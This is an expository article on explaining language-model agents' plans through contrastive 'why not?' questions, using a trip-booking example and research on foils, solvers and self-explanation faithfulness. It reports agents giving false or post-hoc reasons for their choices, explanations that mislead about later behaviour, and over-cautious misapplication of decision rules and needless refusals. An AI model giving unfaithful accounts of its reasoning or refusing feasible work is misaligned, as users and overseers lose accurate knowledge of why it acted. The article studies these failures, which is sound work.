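# Answering "Why Not?" Questions About the Plans of Language-Model Agents

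## What a why-not question about an agent's plan asks

A why-not question has the form "why this rather than that?" and is about something a person or system planned or did. Users now put such questions to language-model agents. The same system that made the choice also writes the explanation, and it can write a fluent one whether or not the explanation is accurate.

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it only produces text, but it becomes a language-model agent when a surrounding program lets it act over several steps. The model writes a call to a tool, such as a flight search or a booking site. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, the model uses that result to write its next call, and they repeat this until the task ends. The plan is the series of steps by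 which the agent is to reach its goal. Some agents write out the whole plan before the first call, while others settle only the next step or two. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the observations that followed them. It can differ from the plan, for example when a hotel named in the plan turns out to be full, and a user can question either.

### A trip to a ten o'clock meeting

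Suppose an agent has to get a user to a 10:00 meeting in another city on a budget of 400. It books an evening train for 120 and a hotel for 180. The user asks why it did not book the morning flight. The flight costs 210 and a taxi from the airport another 45. The plane lands at 08:00, and the taxi reaches the venue at 08:50.

The agent's instructions are to keep a score as low as possible. The score is the cost of the trip plus 1 for every minute by which the arrival falls short of a two-hour margin before the meeting, so that each minute after 08:00 counts like one unit of money:

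score = cost + max(0, minutes of arrival after 08:00)

| Plan | Cost | Arrival | Minutes short | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening train and hotel | 300 | the evening before | 0 | 300 |
| Morning flight and taxi | 255 | 08:50 | 50 | 305 |

The train beats the flight by 5 under the agent's scoring rule. The user's puzzlement is still reasonable, because the flight is 45 cheaper and allows 70 minutes before the meeting. The agent replies that the flight would exceed the budget, but the flight and taxi together cost 255, which leaves 145 unspent. So the agent chose correctly by its own rule but gave a false reason for rejecting the flight.

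### Fact and foil

The idea that explanations compare one thing with another comes from philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton asks why the same cause may explain an event to one person but not to another. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for keeping too little food in reserve. Lipton's solution is that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the inadequate reserves explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries.

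Lipton calls the alternative in such a question the foil, and what happened the fact. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts both terms in surveying what philosophy and psychology could teach the builders of explainable systems. In its example, someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It doesn't answer the question if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat is equally a reason to do either.

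Miller holds that people's why-questions always have a foil, even when nobody states it, while Lipton says only that many do. Miller also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions concern a plain fact, as when a curious person wants to know how something came about. But they grant that people tend to ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, which is usually the case when a user questions a plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed automatically generated plans to 15 people and classed about 90% of the 168 resulting questions as contrastive. The group was small and the researchers classified the questions themselves, but the majority was large.

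Lipton proposes that an answer to a contrastive question must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1979 went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite him too. Likewise, in the trip example, "The train fits the budget" is true, but it cannot explain why the agent took the train rather than the flight, because the flight fits the budget as well. The agent's reply would have been the right kind of explanation if it had been true.

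The 50 minutes made the difference. Without the penalty for a late arrival, the flight wins, 255 to 300. The flight also wins if a missing minute counts for less than 0.9, and the two plans tie if the user is content with a margin of 1 hour 55 minutes. The answer would change with a different foil. If the user had asked about an evening flight, the arrival time would not explain the choice, because both plans would get her there the night before. The explanation would have to come from the prices.

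Removing the penalty is a counterfactual about a cause, whereas the flight is a foil, an outcome the user expected instead. Miller distinguishes the two, and *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) is a reminder that the literature often conflates them.

Contrastive answers are also shorter and more useful for fixing problems. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of causes would include most of what makes the engine run, and removing one of them might only stop the car. The answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" identifies the fault. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) illustrates the difference in length with an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and the programmers of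 such an agent write its goals, and the conditions on each way of reaching them, into an explicit tree. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" lists six beliefs, goals and preferences. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two of them, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that one.

All this depends on knowing the foil. The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, supposedly answered "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the questioner surely wondered why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* tested how people identify the intended foil. Participants read short scenes and chose, for example, whether "Why did Sally open the window?" meant why Sally and not Frank, why open it at all, or why not turn on the air conditioning.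 Other participants judged how likely each alternative was beforehand, how close it was to what happened, and whether it could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with whether the alternative could have happened (0.82, against 0.58 for prior likelihood and 0.62 for closeness). People seem to work out the foil by looking back from the outcome to what could have happened instead.

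Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same scenes to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the people's in 12 of 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two much smaller models matched in only 6 and 5, when guessing among the three options would match in about 5. The models had to reply with a single letter, without room to reason, so the test may understate what an agent in conversation can do. Still, a user who asks only "why the train?" risks having the agent assume the wrong alternative, which the user in the trip example avoided by naming the flight.

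### Three things the user may want to know

Even with the foil fixed, a user who asks "why didn't you take the flight?" may want different kinds of information. She may want the agent's reason for passing over the flight. She may want the best outcome under the foil, which is the result of the best plan that includes the flight. Or she may want the agent's own outcome under the foil, which is the result this agent would reach if it took the flight and then continued by itself.

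The agent's reason is a fact about how it made its choice. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually acts; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) treats this distinction as the usual starting point. Miller similarly distinguishes a justification, which shows why a decision is good, from an explanation of how the system actually reached it. The flight's score of 305 against the train's 300 justifies choosing the train, but the agent may have chosen it for another reason. It may never have searched for flights, or it may have mistakenly added the hotel to the flight and the taxi, which gives 435 and breaks the budget. In the second case, "I passed over the flight because I took it to be over budget" would be a true report of the reason, although the flight is not over budget. In Winikoff's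 coffee agent, the beliefs and preferences behind a choice can be read from the tree in its program. A language model has no such tree unless somebody builds one around it, and what it writes about its reasons is further output, which may or may not describe the computation that produced the choice.

The best outcome under the foil depends on the timetable, the prices, the budget and the scoring rule, not on the agent. If the taxi is the best way in from the airport, the answer for the flight is 305, whoever does the planning. Researchers on automated planning usually mean this outcome. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins et al., 2019), for example, compares a plan for warehouse robots that takes 20.003 time units with one that contains the action the user suggested and takes 23.504.

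The agent's own outcome under the foil can be worse than that, because agents make mistakes after the foil as well as before it. After booking the flight, the agent might book the hotel too, because of the same confusion that could have produced the wrong sum. The trip would then cost 435. On another run the agent might do everything correctly, since a language model usually picks its words with some randomness. The agent's own outcome is therefore often a spread of results, which nobody can work out from the timetable.

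Which of these matters depends on what the user wants to do next. If she plans to book the flight herself, she needs the best outcome. If she plans to tell the agent to take the flight and let it finish the job, she needs the agent's own outcome, and the best outcome could badly mislead her. The reason is most useful to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next trip or how to change its instructions.

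Lipton's essay helps to show another difference between asking about the reason and asking about the two outcomes. A question about outcomes concerns what would have followed if the agent had booked the flight. A question about the reason also concerns what would have had to be different earlier for the agent to choose the flight. Lipton accepts that questions about the past like this are much less determinate, because many different pasts could have led to the other result. Naming a specific foil narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one. In the trip example, a looser scoring rule, a cheaper ticket or a more expensive hotel would each have led the agent to choose the flight.

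### When an answer matches

An answer matches when its claim about the foil agrees with the result of solving for the foil or executing it. "The flight would exceed the budget" does not match, because the budget is 400 and solving for the flight gives a cost of 255. "The flight would score slightly worse than the train" does match, because the flight scores 305 and the train scores 300, and lower is better.

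Anyone who reports a match has to state which outcome the answer was compared with. If the agent books the flight and then a needless hotel, the budget claim is false for the best outcome but happens to be true for the agent's own outcome. The claim that the flight would score 305 matches only the best outcome. A match also doesn't show that the answer gives the agent's actual reason. An agent that never looked at flights could work out the 305 after the user asked, and its answer would match perfectly while giving a false impression of how it had chosen. Some answers, such as "I preferred to play it safe", make no claim about the foil that could turn out wrong, so they should get no credit for not being contradicted.

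### Five ways of answering

An agent, or the people who run it, can answer the user's question in five ways, listed below roughly from least to most work. The order is only approximate because formulating a problem for a solver can take days of work the first time and almost none afterwards.

1. The model answers in its own words. For the trip this needs only the user's question and the conversation so far, and the false claim about the budget is an answer of this kind.
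2. The answer comes from a record of what the agent considered while it was planning. The record would have to show whether the flight ever came up, at what price and arrival time, and on what ground the agent dropped it. Such a record bears mainly on the agent's reason.
3. A solver plans the trip again under a foil constraint, a condition that forces the flight to be part of the plan. It needs the trip as a formal problem, with every train, flight, hotel and taxi, the budget and the scoring rule, and it yields the best outcome under the foil.
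4. A simulator, or a learned model of how the world responds, predicts what would follow from taking the flight. It would have to get the taxi ride right and, if the user cares about the agent's own outcome, the agent's later bookings too.
5. The agent runs again with the flight imposed at the branching point, the step of the trajectory at which the foil replaces the fact. This takes a booking site restored to its state before the train purchase, or a copy on which bookings cost nothing, and enough repeated runs to show how far the agent's own outcome varies.

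## Turning the user's question into a testable alternative

A user who asks "Why didn't you take the morning flight?" hasn't said whether an earlier flight would do, whether the agent may still book a hotel, or whether everything the agent did before buying the train ticket should stand. An agent that answers in its own words can leave these points vague, but each must be settled before the alternative can be tested with a solver, a simulator or a second run of the agent, because all three methods require a foil constraint that a given plan either meets or breaks.

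### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues worked out which constraints such a system needs by collecting questions from people. The 15 participants in the study mentioned earlier, none of whom worked in planning, watched three animated plans: a family of five crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They then watched each animation again and wrote down questions until they could think of no more. They could ask about anything for the first animation, but for the other two the researchers told them to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan.

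Of the 168 questions, 157 were why-questions. The instruction for the later animations may have encouraged these, but 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation were why-questions too. The researchers sorted the questions by the foil they contained and worked out a constraint for each type. The trip examples are added here.

| Question | Times asked | Foil constraint | Example from the trip |
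|---|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan, rather than absent? | 75 | A may not occur | No hotel |
| Why A in this state, rather than B? | 35 | Keep the plan up to that state, do B there, plan the rest afresh | Buy the flight at the moment when the agent bought the train ticket |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | A must occur somewhere | The plan includes the flight |
| Why A before B, rather than after? | 10 | A may occur only after B | Buy the train ticket only after booking the hotel |
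| Why A outside this time window, rather than only inside it? | 6 | A may occur only inside the window | Travel by train only before 18:00 |
| Why A at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | A must occur, and only before or after the shifted time | Take the train at least two hours later |
| Why is A not in this time window? | 2 | A must occur inside the window and may also occur outside it | Search for fares between 12:00 and 13:00, besides any other searches |
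| Anything else | 17 | None | |

Participants may have had a more specific alternative in mind for some of those 75 questions, because the researchers took any unstated foil to be the absence of the action. Participants who thought an action was missing tended to name the one it should have replaced. For example, one asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. The question about the flight is of this kind, although the user didn't mention the train.

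Why-questions may also matter less to users than these counts suggest. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched videos or read reports of household robots at work. The largest groups were about the details of what the robot had done (21.4%), what it could do (12.6%) and how well it had performed (10.7%). When participants rated how important it was for the robot to be able to answer each of their questions, why-questions ranked second from the bottom, and questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and make sure it acted correctly ranked highest. But Krarup's participants had a plan to examine and knew its rules, whereas Wachowiak and colleagues asked for half of the questions to go beyond what the video showed. Why-not questions are probably a larger share of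 what people ask when they are checking a plan than when they are deciding whether to have a robot at home.

### The point at which the alternative enters

Two similar constraints in the table can lead to different answers. One requires an action to occur somewhere in the plan, and the other requires it at a particular moment. Krarup and colleagues give an example set in a warehouse like the one Cashmore and colleagues used, where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. The original plan again takes 20.003 time units. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet. If Tom must load it at some point, the planner finds a plan that takes 23.502 time units. If Tom must load it at the moment when the original plan has him preparing a shelf, no plan works. Both robots would then be holding pallets, which they can't unload onto an unprepared shelf, and a robot can't prepare a shelf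 while holding a pallet. The user's question could mean either constraint, so the answer could be that the plan would take about 3.5 time units longer or that no such plan exists.

In the trip example, the score also depends on where the flight enters the plan. If the agent takes the flight before buying anything, the score is 305. If it switches to the flight just before booking the hotel, it has already spent 120 on a train ticket. If that ticket is non-refundable, the cost rises to 375 and the score to 425. Winikoff offers a reasonable rule, which is to branch at X when a user asks "why X and not F?" The user presumably accepts everything before X, since a cooperative speaker would otherwise have asked about the earlier step. In this example, the rule puts the branching point at the train purchase.

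A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way the user did not intend. When Krarup and colleagues required Jerry to deliver the first pallet only after the second, the planner had Tom deliver the first pallet instead. A user who wants to see Jerry make both deliveries in that order also has to require that Jerry make both.

### "This flight" and "any flight"

Krarup and colleagues point out that a foil is normally partial, meaning that it adds a few requirements to the plan and leaves the rest open. *RADAR-X*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, describes a system that helps a fire chief plan a response to a fire. It defines a foil as a set of actions, possibly with conditions on their order, that stands for every plan containing those actions and meeting those conditions. Even "the morning flight that lands at 08:00" fits several plans, with a taxi or a bus from the airport, and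 with or without an unnecessary hotel room.

The wording of the constraint determines how many plans the foil admits. Suppose there are two more flights. One costs 257 and lands at 07:10, and the taxi gets the user to the venue at 08:00. The other costs 100 and leaves the evening before, but she then needs the hotel as well as the taxi.

| Plan | Cost | Arrival | Minutes short | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
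| Evening train and hotel | 300 | the evening before | 0 | 300 |
| Flight landing at 08:00 | 255 | 08:50 | 50 | 305 |
| Flight landing at 07:10 | 302 | 08:00 | 0 | 302 |
| Evening flight and hotel | 325 | the evening before | 0 | 325 |

If the constraint is "this flight", the best outcome is still 305, and the flight loses to the train because it arrives late. If the constraint is "any flight", the best outcome is 302, from a flight that arrives on time but loses because it costs 2 more. The train wins both comparisons, but the explanation for one is wrong for the other.

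The choice of constraint can also change the verdict. If the 07:10 flight cost 240, that plan would score 285, and testing "any flight" would show that the agent had missed a plan 15 points better than its own. Testing "this flight" would still show the agent's plan ahead by 5, so a narrow constraint can leave a mistake undetected. With a broad constraint, though, the agent can end up answering a question the user didn't ask, for instance if the user wanted the 08:00 arrival because a colleague was on that plane.

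Partial foils also affect how much evidence a claim needs. One workable plan is enough to show that the user could fly, but to show that she could not, an answer has to rule out every plan that includes a flight. An agent that looked up one fare and found it too high has not done that. Valmeekam and colleagues include this requirement in their definition, under which an explanation refutes a foil only if it leaves no valid plan that fits the foil. They note that because the system knows only the partial foil, it may have to rule out plans the user never had in mind, which makes the explanation longer.

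### When the user names no foil

Winikoff handles unstated foils by listing the candidates. Intuitively, a valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done in place of the fact. Checking this directly would require exploring possible runs of the agent, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the programmer's tree of goals. The fact and the foil must lie on different branches of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action on its branch. When the coffee agent fetches its own staff card, valid foils include fetching a colleague's card, setting off for the office of a colleague called Ann, and setting off for the coffee shop. Taking a coffee pod in Ann's office is not a valid foil, because the agent must first walk there. If the user names no foil, the answer keeps every reason that is relevant to at least one valid foil. This makes the answer longer but covers whichever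 foil the user meant.

A language-model agent without such a tree can call any of its tools with almost any arguments at each step, so it has too many alternatives to cover in one answer. It has to guess the foil, as a human listener does. Besch and Gerstenberg give an example of how the outcome guides people's guesses. Only Frank is known to want cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader may expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader can infer that she is hot too, or is doing Frank a favour, and the most likely alternative becomes Sally turning on the air conditioning. An agent could likewise use what it did to guess the foil from the options still open when it acted.

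It is doubtful that current models reason this way. In the same experiments, people's judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for 67% of the variation in their choices of foil, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2 and 31% for Llama-3.1-70B. Besch and Gerstenberg also told participants to assume that the questioner had the same knowledge as they had, whereas a user often knows less than the agent, and sometimes more. Written questions also lack the stress on a word that would mark the contrast in speech. The researchers conclude that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil.

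Even people with a definite alternative in mind do not always ask about it. Valmeekam and colleagues had 35 students choose a plan for a delivery problem and then showed them the system's plan, which looked invalid given what they knew. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 chose to ask why the system had not suggested their own plan, and 20 chose to ask why it had suggested its plan rather than any other. These were the only two options, so the study doesn't show what the students would have asked unprompted, but it suggests that an agent should expect many questions that don't name a specific alternative to test.

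The easiest remedy is for the agent to state its reading before testing it, for example by asking "Do you mean the flight that lands at 08:00, or any flight?" RADAR-X does something similar for spoken questions. It displays the foil it has recognised and asks the user to confirm it before replacing the plan, mainly because speech recognition makes mistakes.

### A foil as a sign of what the user wants

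Valmeekam and colleagues also treat a foil as evidence of the user's unstated preferences, even when the foil is infeasible. In their example, the fire chief's foil is a plan with small engines, big engines, a social media post and a statement to the press. In the system's model, the chief cannot deploy both kinds of engine. The chief also cannot make a separate press statement after the post, because journalists will pick up the news from social media.

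When the actions in a foil conflict, RADAR-X can respond in three ways. It can find the plan that keeps as much of the foil as possible by heavily penalizing each dropped action. In the example, this keeps the small engines and the press statement, which may be the two actions the chief cares about less. It can also show the chief each conflicting pair and ask which action to give up, or list the largest combinations that would work, of which there are four here, and let the chief pick. The searches for conflicting pairs and for the largest combinations both took about 30 seconds on the example. The number of subsets to check roughly doubles with each action in the foil, so long foils could take a long time to check.

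If foils reveal preferences, the user may have asked about the flight because she would rather sleep at home. A different constraint, "no night away", would then serve her better. It allows both morning flights, and an early train if there is one, but excludes the evening flight. That foils reveal preferences is a hypothesis, though, and the study with the 35 students did not test it. Krarup and colleagues point out that users also ask such questions to challenge a plan or explore the alternatives. An agent that changed the booking because of a question would sometimes be acting on a preference the user doesn't have.

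### Imposing the foil on a language-model agent

For a planner, the constraint is part of the problem, so a plan that breaks it is not a solution. A language-model agent isn't guaranteed to follow the constraint. Its operators can impose a foil in several ways, and each can go wrong.

The easiest way to test the alternative is to give the agent an instruction, such as "take the 08:00 flight". The agent may overlook it, particularly if the booking comes many steps later, or it may look at the arrival time and decide that the train serves the user better. A subtler problem is that an agent that obeys may take the instruction as a sign that the user cares more about price than punctuality, and then choose a slow bus from the airport as well. The result would then reflect both the flight and the agent's changed view of the user.

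Operators can instead change which tools the agent may call. Removing the train-booking tool doesn't impose the foil, because the agent can book a coach. It doesn't rule out the fact either if the agent has a web browser and can buy the train ticket on the railway's site. Forcing a call to the flight-booking tool is stricter, but the agent may still book another flight or invent a flight number unless the operators also fix the arguments. Limiting the output, as Besch and Gerstenberg did with their single-letter replies, is stricter still, but it controls only the output's form.

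A third method replaces the step itself. The operators edit the trajectory so that it shows the agent buying the flight at the branching point, carry out that purchase, and let the agent continue. This guarantees the foil for at least one step. But the earlier text may still contain the agent's argument for the train, and after reading it the agent may treat the flight as a mistake, cancel it and buy the train ticket.

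The last method is a checker, a program that inspects the plan or the finished run and rejects it if the foil is missing. It catches an agent that openly ignores the foil, however the operators imposed it. But a checker that only looks for a flight booking will pass a run in which the agent books the flight, cancels it for free and takes the train. That run scores 300, and the comparison would then seem to show that flying makes no difference. If the checker rejects many runs, the ones that pass may be untypical, and if none pass, this shows only that the agent didn't find a plan with the flight.

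Although formal planners obey their constraints, a forced action may achieve little. Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom does not prepare shelf 4. When they required that action, the planner added a detour for Tom to prepare the shelf and left the rest of the plan much the same, which took 23.004 time units instead of 20.003. The plan would have worked without the detour. They then required the action to contribute to a goal through an unbroken chain of causes. In the new plan, which took 29.003 time units, Tom puts a pallet on shelf 4 and picks it up again before delivering it elsewhere, so preparing the shelf is formally necessary but still useless. Ruling out every such manoeuvre would probably take an extended search, with repeated replanning that forbids superfluous actions. Krarup and colleagues also doubt whether these manoeuvres should always be ruled out, since a user may only want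 to know whether the plan has room for an extra action.

For the trip, the check should be that the user is on the flight when it leaves and that no train ticket or hotel room remains in the final bookings. Checking only that the agent called the flight-booking tool is too weak. Whoever runs the test should also count how many runs comply, because averaging over all of them can mislead. If seven runs out of ten take the flight and score 305, while three switch back to the train and score 300, the average is 303.5, which understates the cost of flying by 1.5.

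Whether to count the three runs depends on which outcome the user asked about. An estimate of the best outcome under the foil should leave them out, because they give no information about it. If she wants to know what will happen when she tells this agent to take the flight, the estimate should include them, since she would end up on the train three times in ten.

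## Letting the model answer in its own words

The easiest way to answer the user is to ask the agent. The program around the model adds "Why didn't you take the morning flight?" to the end of the conversation, and the model writes a reply.

### How the answer comes about

When someone asks the question, the model's input contains the agent's instructions, its tool calls, their results and the plan, if the agent wrote one. It may also contain the reasoning that the model wrote before each call, unless the operators have removed it. The model answers by continuing this text. It doesn't search for flights again, and it doesn't calculate how a plan with the flight would score unless it does so in its reply. It also has no separate record of why it bought the train ticket.

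This makes the false claim about the budget easy to understand. The conversation includes a budget and a flight that the agent didn't book, and the user asks why. People often reject flights because they're too expensive, so that answer fits the conversation, and nothing in the procedure compares 255 with 400.

The same procedure can also give a true answer. If the agent searched for flights, the fare and the arrival time are in the conversation, and the model can add the taxi, count the 50 missing minutes and reply that the flight scores 305 against 300. If the agent wrote "the flight lands too late" before it bought the ticket, the model can repeat that. If the agent never looked at flights, the model can still estimate what a short flight costs and how slow a taxi is at eight in the morning. The model may also have information about its own tendencies that a reader could not work out from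 the conversation.

The method's other advantage is that it can take any question. Krarup and colleagues found no constraint for 17 of the 168 questions they collected, and a solver can't answer "why didn't you choose something less tiring?" unless somebody has included tiredness in the problem. A model can answer both kinds of question, and it can also address the agent's reason, which a solver can't.

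### Whether the transcript contains the reasons

Repeating the reasons in the transcript is only useful if the agent acted on them. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with language-model agents playing Texas Hold'em poker. In poker, a program can estimate the chance of winning and derive a sensible action to compare with the agent's. Wang examined whether the agent carries out the decision it states and whether that decision follows from the reasoning before it.

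The agents nearly always did what they said. When they had to state the decision on a line of its own, Claude Haiku 4.5 did something different in 0.7% of cases, DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8%. Wang also tried a simple program that looked for the decision in the free text, and by that measure Haiku contradicted itself 26.4% of the time and Flash-Lite 22.0%. Most of these apparent contradictions were the program's errors, because the reasoning mentions several possible actions and the program often picked the wrong one. Anyone checking why-not answers automatically will have the same problem, and would do better to have the agent state the flight's cost and arrival time on separate lines.

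The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the amount it must pay to stay in, as a share of the pot including that payment), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call. In one hand Haiku wrote 0.42 for its chance and 0.167 for the pot odds and restated the rule correctly, but it called when the rule required a raise, commenting that the hand had only "marginal strength".

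Misapplications like this made up 33.4% of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could interpret. Another 37.8% began with a poor estimate of the chance of winning, and the rest were close calls. Of the misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's interpretable errors.

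If a user had asked Haiku why it didn't raise, an answer citing the pot odds and the rule in the transcript would have sounded rigorous, even though they favoured raising. An explanation of the trip could go wrong in a similar way. An agent might write down scores of 300 and 305, then take the train out of general caution, as it would have done at 300 and 295. An answer citing the scores would report them correctly but give the wrong reason for the choice.

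Nobody in Wang's study asked the agents afterwards about an alternative. Agreement between text and action also doesn't show that the text produced the action. One way to test that is to change the text. *Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a case in which an agent had to accept a premise denying that humans cause climate change, and still gave almost the same final answer as before, with a similarity of 0.97. The paper concludes that the written reasoning was a justification added afterwards. The agent may instead have known that the premise was false and corrected for it, which most users would welcome. On either reading, the final answer didn't depend on the premise in the transcript.

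### Saying that something can't be done

The agent in the trip example claimed that the flight was impossible within the budget. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a travel-planning benchmark, tested how often agents get such claims right. It has 800 requests and an invented but consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars in 375 cities. Of the requests, 267 are impossible. A third of these name a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist, a third need a flight between two cities that no airline connects, and a third have a budget below the cost of the cheapest possible trip. An agent scores on an impossible request only if it refuses and names the right cause, which a program independently works out from the database.

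GPT-5.6 did this for 97.0% of the impossible requests. The median across the 15 agents was 84.3%, and the weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored 23.2%. A strong agent that has just searched the database can therefore usually say why a request can't be met. This is the best evidence for free-form answers about the world.

However, this result comes from an easier task than answering the user's question. The agents could make up to 15 tool calls before they answered, whereas an agent asked about the flight afterwards may never have looked it up. They only had to name the type of cause, not how far a trip exceeded the budget. The score also covers only impossible requests, so refusing possible ones doesn't lower it. DeepSeek-V3.2 named the right cause for 91.0% of the impossible requests but produced a fully correct plan for only 4.9% of the possible ones. These figures don't show how many of its failures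 were needless refusals.

Most alternatives that users ask about are, like the flight, possible but worse. To say how much worse, an agent needs a good plan that includes the alternative. Even GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for only 46.2% of the TREK requests that could be met, and the median agent for 6.6%. Most of the difficulty came from travellers' unstated needs, such as those of a family with children, so the figures probably understate how well agents handle prices and times. They still give little reason to trust an agent's offhand estimate of how a whole trip would have turned out.

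### Predicting the model from its explanation

Most research on models' explanations of themselves asks whether the explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do with a similar input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for free-text explanations under the name counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers collect related questions, leave out those on which the explanation implies nothing, and compute

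precision = questions on which the model answers as the reader inferred / questions on which the reader could infer an answer

A second measure, generality, records how varied those questions are.

A precise explanation correctly predicts what the model will do, but it can still be false. If the model answers that penguins can fly, then "all birds can fly" is precise but false. Likewise, suppose an agent that always adds a needless hotel explains that flights go over budget. The user can predict its next booking from this explanation, but she learns nothing true about the best plan with the flight.

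To judge a claim about the world, researchers need an answer from another source. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes a test in which researchers grade language models' explanations of another system's choices against exact results from probabilistic model checking, a method that computes the probabilities of a system's possible outcomes. Other studies compare models' explanations with ones derived from a solver, or execute the corrections that models propose. The studies in the rest of this section compare an explanation only with the model's own later answers.

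Chen and colleagues tested how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered related questions the way their explanations implied. This measure, called precision, was about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Muslim-majority countries, but when asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it said no. When the models had to defend answers they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They still wrote explanations for those answers, so an agent can probably explain any booking it finds in its transcript, even one it did not choose.

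Precision also didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. So users can't tell whether an answer describes the model correctly by how sensible it sounds, and training a model to write answers people like may not make the answers more accurate.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its open-ended output were less reliable for medical suggestions than for news summaries. The researchers had the model split each explanation into single points, then checked what share of them appeared in its output for a similar input. The share was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Planning a trip is more like the medical case, because the right choice depends on many details of the situation. The medical figures are less certain,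 though, because the model split only 57% of those explanations correctly.

A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader can often guess the next answer without one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had five other models predict each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

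normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Most tasks required a yes/no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

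The same study contains the best evidence that a model knows something about itself. It compared each model's explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation predicted its later answers better, even when the other model was stronger. This supports asking the agent that made the choice to explain it, rather than giving its transcript to a more capable model.

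But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, and its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A user who asked "why didn't you swerve?" would have received a principle that the model didn't follow in the next case.

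People gain less from explanations than models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of the added confidence may come from seeing the question a second time. One participant read in GPT-4's explanation that delivering mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

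When language models made the predictions in the same study, explanations improved accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger predictor and 30 for the weaker. These averages cover more models and questions than the test with people, so the two results aren't exactly comparable. But on the questions that both answered, the models' predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured with models as predictors may therefore overstate how much the same explanations would help people.

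A why-not answer always comes after the choice, and explanations written then may be weaker than reasoning written before it. Chen and colleagues found little difference between the two, as did Hong and Roth in the study with 28 people. However, Hong and Roth (2026) found a large difference in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where they tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. Explanations written after the answer improved another model's predictions by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before it improved them by 18 to 24.

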